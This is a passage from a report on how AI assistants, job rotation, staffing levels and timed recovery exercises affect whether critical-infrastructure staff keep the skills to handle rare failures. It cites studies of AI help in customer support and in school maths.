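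Maharaj, in Broadband Library, hopes such AI systems will preserve institutional memory and train newcomers. Experts who help build them have to explain how they narrow down the causes of a fault, which they may never have put into words before. The company can use those explanations for training even if the AI performs poorly. He also warns that the work falls on the people with the least time for it, and that mistaken explanations will make the AI worse.

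The best evidence that an AI assistant can teach comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied about 5,000 support agents, some of whom received suggestions from an AI trained on past conversations, especially those of the most successful agents. Productivity rose by about 15% on average, and less experienced agents gained most. When the AI was temporarily unavailable, agents who had used it still worked better than before they had it, which suggests they had learned some of what the best agents knew.

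In contrast, Bastani and colleagues found evidence of harm in an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish school students. Those who practised mathematics with a standard chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems correctly than students without it, but scored 17% lower in a later exam without the chatbot. A version that gave hints prepared by teachers largely avoided this harm. The way an assistant helps may therefore matter as much as the information it has.

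Control rooms differ from both settings. A support agent handles many problems a day and soon finds out whether an answer worked, while an operator may see a particular type of failure only once in ten years. The operator could then follow the assistant's advice, restore the supply, and learn very little. Operators might be more likely to learn if they were asked for their own diagnosis before seeing the advice, as with switching plans.

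The opposite danger is that the knowledge ends up only in the assistant, though the evidence for this is still mostly indirect. At the Japanese chemical plant with a learned controller, experienced staff get less practice at setting the valves that AI now controls. A company with a good assistant may also see less need to train successors, and its knowledge-loss scores would fall because the expert's knowledge now counts as documented.

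The company could lose access to that documentation when it most needs it, because an assistant that runs in a supplier's data centre will be out of reach during the isolation that CI Fortify asks companies to prepare for. A new version of the assistant may also answer an old question differently, and nobody will notice if everyone who knew the answer has retired. The company can reduce both risks by keeping the interviews and the reasons for settings in a form that people can read without the AI, with a paper copy of what they need in an emergency.

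Experts may also be reluctant to contribute. According to the IAEA, some employees see their knowledge as personal property or fear that the company won't need them once they have shared it. That fear is more reasonable when the company is putting the knowledge into software.

### Rotation, minimum staffing and timed recovery

The IAEA lists job rotation, shadowing, mentoring and cross-training as ways to pass knowledge on, but doesn't report how well any of them works. Companies use them mainly out of custom and because they make sense. Rotation gives each person less practice. If a task comes up twelve times a year and one engineer always does it, she gets plenty of practice, but the company depends on her. If four people take turns, each does it three times a year. If automation reduced the task to twice a year, each of the four would do it once every two years and probably forget much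 of it in between. Rotation would then need to be combined with extra practice.

Companies also set minimum staffing largely by custom unless they tie the number to a particular emergency. A 2001 report for the British safety regulator HSE described a method for doing this. Assessors take a scenario, such as a leak at night, and check whether the people on shift could detect it, diagnose it and recover in time. This is more useful than a fixed number because it can show that two operators are enough for one failure and too few for another. The method still relies on the assessors' judgement, and it isn't evidence that plants using it have fewer accidents.

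Timing a recovery measures more directly whether people can step in. The company creates or simulates a failure, then records how long the staff on duty take to notice it, decide what to do and restore the service. Researchers have successfully used timing to compare groups, as in the refresher study at Merck, but real failures are too rare to show how well these times predict performance in an emergency. Comparing results also requires knowing whether the staff expected the exercise, whether the usual software was off, and whether it was their first attempt.

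The times crews take in exercises are more informative than a count of passes. If crews succeed in nine exercises out of ten, a 95% confidence interval for their true success rate runs from about 60% to 98%, which is too wide to show whether they are getting better or worse. Suppose the water company allows 90 minutes to restart a pump, and its crews take 62 minutes in the first year, 74 in the second and 86 in the third. They pass every time, but if the trend continues, they will exceed the limit in the fourth year.
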